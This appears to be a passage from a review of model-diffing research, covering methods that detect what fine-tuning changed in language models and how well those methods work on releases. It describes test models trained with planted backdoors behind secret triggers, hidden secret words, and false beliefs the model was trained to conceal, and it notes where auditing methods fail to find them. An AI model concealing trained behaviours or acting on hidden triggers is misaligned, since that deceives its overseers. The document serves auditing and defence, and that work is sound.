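If a model was fine-tuned on only one subject, a much simpler comparison can reveal that subject. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. At each of the first five tokens, they subtract the original's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's and average the differences across passages.

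They interpret this average difference in two ways. A tool called Patchscope inserts it into a model's activations and records which words the model predicts. They also use it to steer the fine-tuned model. One of their test models had acquired a preference for cats after training only on number sequences, as in the experiments on subliminal learning. For this model, the words Patchscope recovered included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the model was steered and asked for a joke about a barista, its answer included a line about "cozy cat coffee".

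Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models, made from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give bad advice, six had learned to hint at a secret word, and one had learned to prefer cats. An agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. Each of its queries sent one prompt to both the original model and the fine-tuned one. Another model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 typically meant that the agent had identified the general subject, and higher grades required specific details.

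| What the agent had | Queries allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Replies only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The trace appears to be a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a model can reduce its error by always shifting towards baking, even at the start of an unrelated text. When the researchers removed this shift from three of the models, all three got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

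Mixing ordinary data into the fine-tuning set weakens the trace. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning examples was enough to reduce it significantly, and with equal amounts the agent's average grade fell to 2 or below. However, some models then learned the false facts less well.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works better on mixed data and needs only the models' output scores. At each position in a set of ordinary texts, the method lists the 100 tokens whose scores have risen most since fine-tuning, then counts how often each token appears on these lists. A thousand texts of 30 tokens each are usually enough. The method found more relevant words than the activation differences did at every mixture tested, up to two ordinary texts per fine-tuning example, and the agent also got better grades with it.

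Kocher and colleagues also tried it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to conceal them. The most frequent tokens were related to at least a third of these beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, matched the belief that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate. Some matches are loose. The token "math" counted as a match for the belief that answers should reassure users that mathematics can be difficult. Without the list of beliefs, an examiner would have learned from that token only that something about mathematics had changed.

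Single words are often ambiguous, so Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, convert activation differences into sentences. They jointly train one model to describe a list of activations in words and another to reconstruct the list from the description. The descriptions revealed the secret word in most of the models trained to hide one. On models trained to give bad advice, the method did better than examining replies alone but worse than the best existing methods.

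### Testing the methods on known differences

Measuring a hit rate requires knowing the right answer, so researchers use models with planted differences. In a typical test from *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers added small adapters to Mistral and Qwen models, including one that made the models promote an invented dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse. Their method found features whose most typical texts mentioned the brand by name.

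Testing a method on a planted difference can still mislead if the altered model is compared only with the original. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. For each backdoored model, they trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For some of the backdoors, one method ranked the trigger first or second among all possible tokens, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the controls. The method had found something the model learned to recognise in its training prompts, whether or not it caused any unusual behaviour. Refusal words that seemed to reveal another backdoor were also a false detection.

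Complicated methods are also worth checking against simple ones. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods on replies to 1,000 real user prompts. In the simple method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of replies, and similar differences are then grouped together. The other method runs all the replies through a separate model with a sparse dictionary and looks for features that are more common in one model's replies. The two methods' hypotheses were about equally accurate on new prompts. The simple method described behaviour in more general terms. For example, it reported a greater use of tables where the dictionary method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. Only the simple method detected that a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice wrote much shorter replies, averaging 68 tokens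 instead of 496.

Both methods failed on a Gemma model that other researchers had trained to assume the user is a woman. The methods correctly detected that the model's replies were shorter and less detailed, but missed the planted behaviour. Kempf and colleagues later found that the assumption almost never showed in the replies they had collected. A method that uses only replies cannot find a behaviour that none of the prompts bring out.

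Google DeepMind's *Building and Evaluating Model Diffing Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes its own prompts to look for differences between two models. The agent has up to ten turns per investigation to question both models, and it must assume they are identical until it finds strong evidence otherwise. When the models were identical, it seldom reported a difference.

The team then planted behaviours that occurred only under certain conditions, such as replying in French to prompts of under 30 words. The agent was better at identifying the behaviour than the condition. For subtle changes, such as different indentation in code, it nearly always did better than a similar agent that could question only the altered model. But it too missed the Gemma model's assumption about gender. Google DeepMind attributes this to the test model's training, which had caused other, more noticeable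 changes. Real updates may well have the same problem, since they usually change many things at once.

### Ordinary releases

Success on narrow fine-tunes is weak evidence that a method will work on an ordinary release. In narrow fine-tuning, every training example pushes the model in a similar direction, and *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that the planted changes lie mostly along one dominant direction in the weights. A commercial update combines many kinds of training. When Minder and colleagues applied their activation method to ordinary chat training, they found little or no readable trace. The method might therefore reveal little about an update like Composer 2, which had continued pretraining on code followed by reinforcement learning.

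But a narrow final stage of training may still be visible. Minder and colleagues also compared some of their fine-tuned chat models with the original base models, so the difference included all of the chat training. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning about as well as before.

Several other methods have found differences between real releases. Kempf and colleagues compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview from September 2025. Both of their methods detected more tables in the preview's replies, and the dictionary method also detected more mathematical notation. Google had documented neither change, but a direct count confirmed both. The share of replies with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with equations from 5.2% to 11.1%.

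Google DeepMind's agent compared several pairs of Gemini models, with 50 investigations per pair. The reported differences included these:

- Asked for instructions for serious violence, Gemini 2.5 Pro often added the number of a suicide helpline to its refusal. Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the request mentioned self-harm.
- Gemini 3 Flash could write a text of exactly 37 words, while Gemini 2.5 Flash often missed the target.
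- In stories about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always made the hero a man and often named him Elias Thorne. Gemini 2.5 Flash varied both the sex and the name.

A language model chose these findings as the most interesting of nearly 50 per pair, and the team confirmed only some of the findings by spot checks. The chosen findings are useful leads, but they do not show how many of the agent's findings were correct.

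In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues used crosscoders to compare Google's Gemma-2-9b-it with a released version that had further training on preferences. They found that the concepts the further-trained version had gained mainly strengthened safety mechanisms.

Once a method has identified a difference, an examiner can usually measure it directly, as Kempf and colleagues did by counting tables. Measuring what a method has missed is much harder, because nobody has a complete list of the differences between two real releases.
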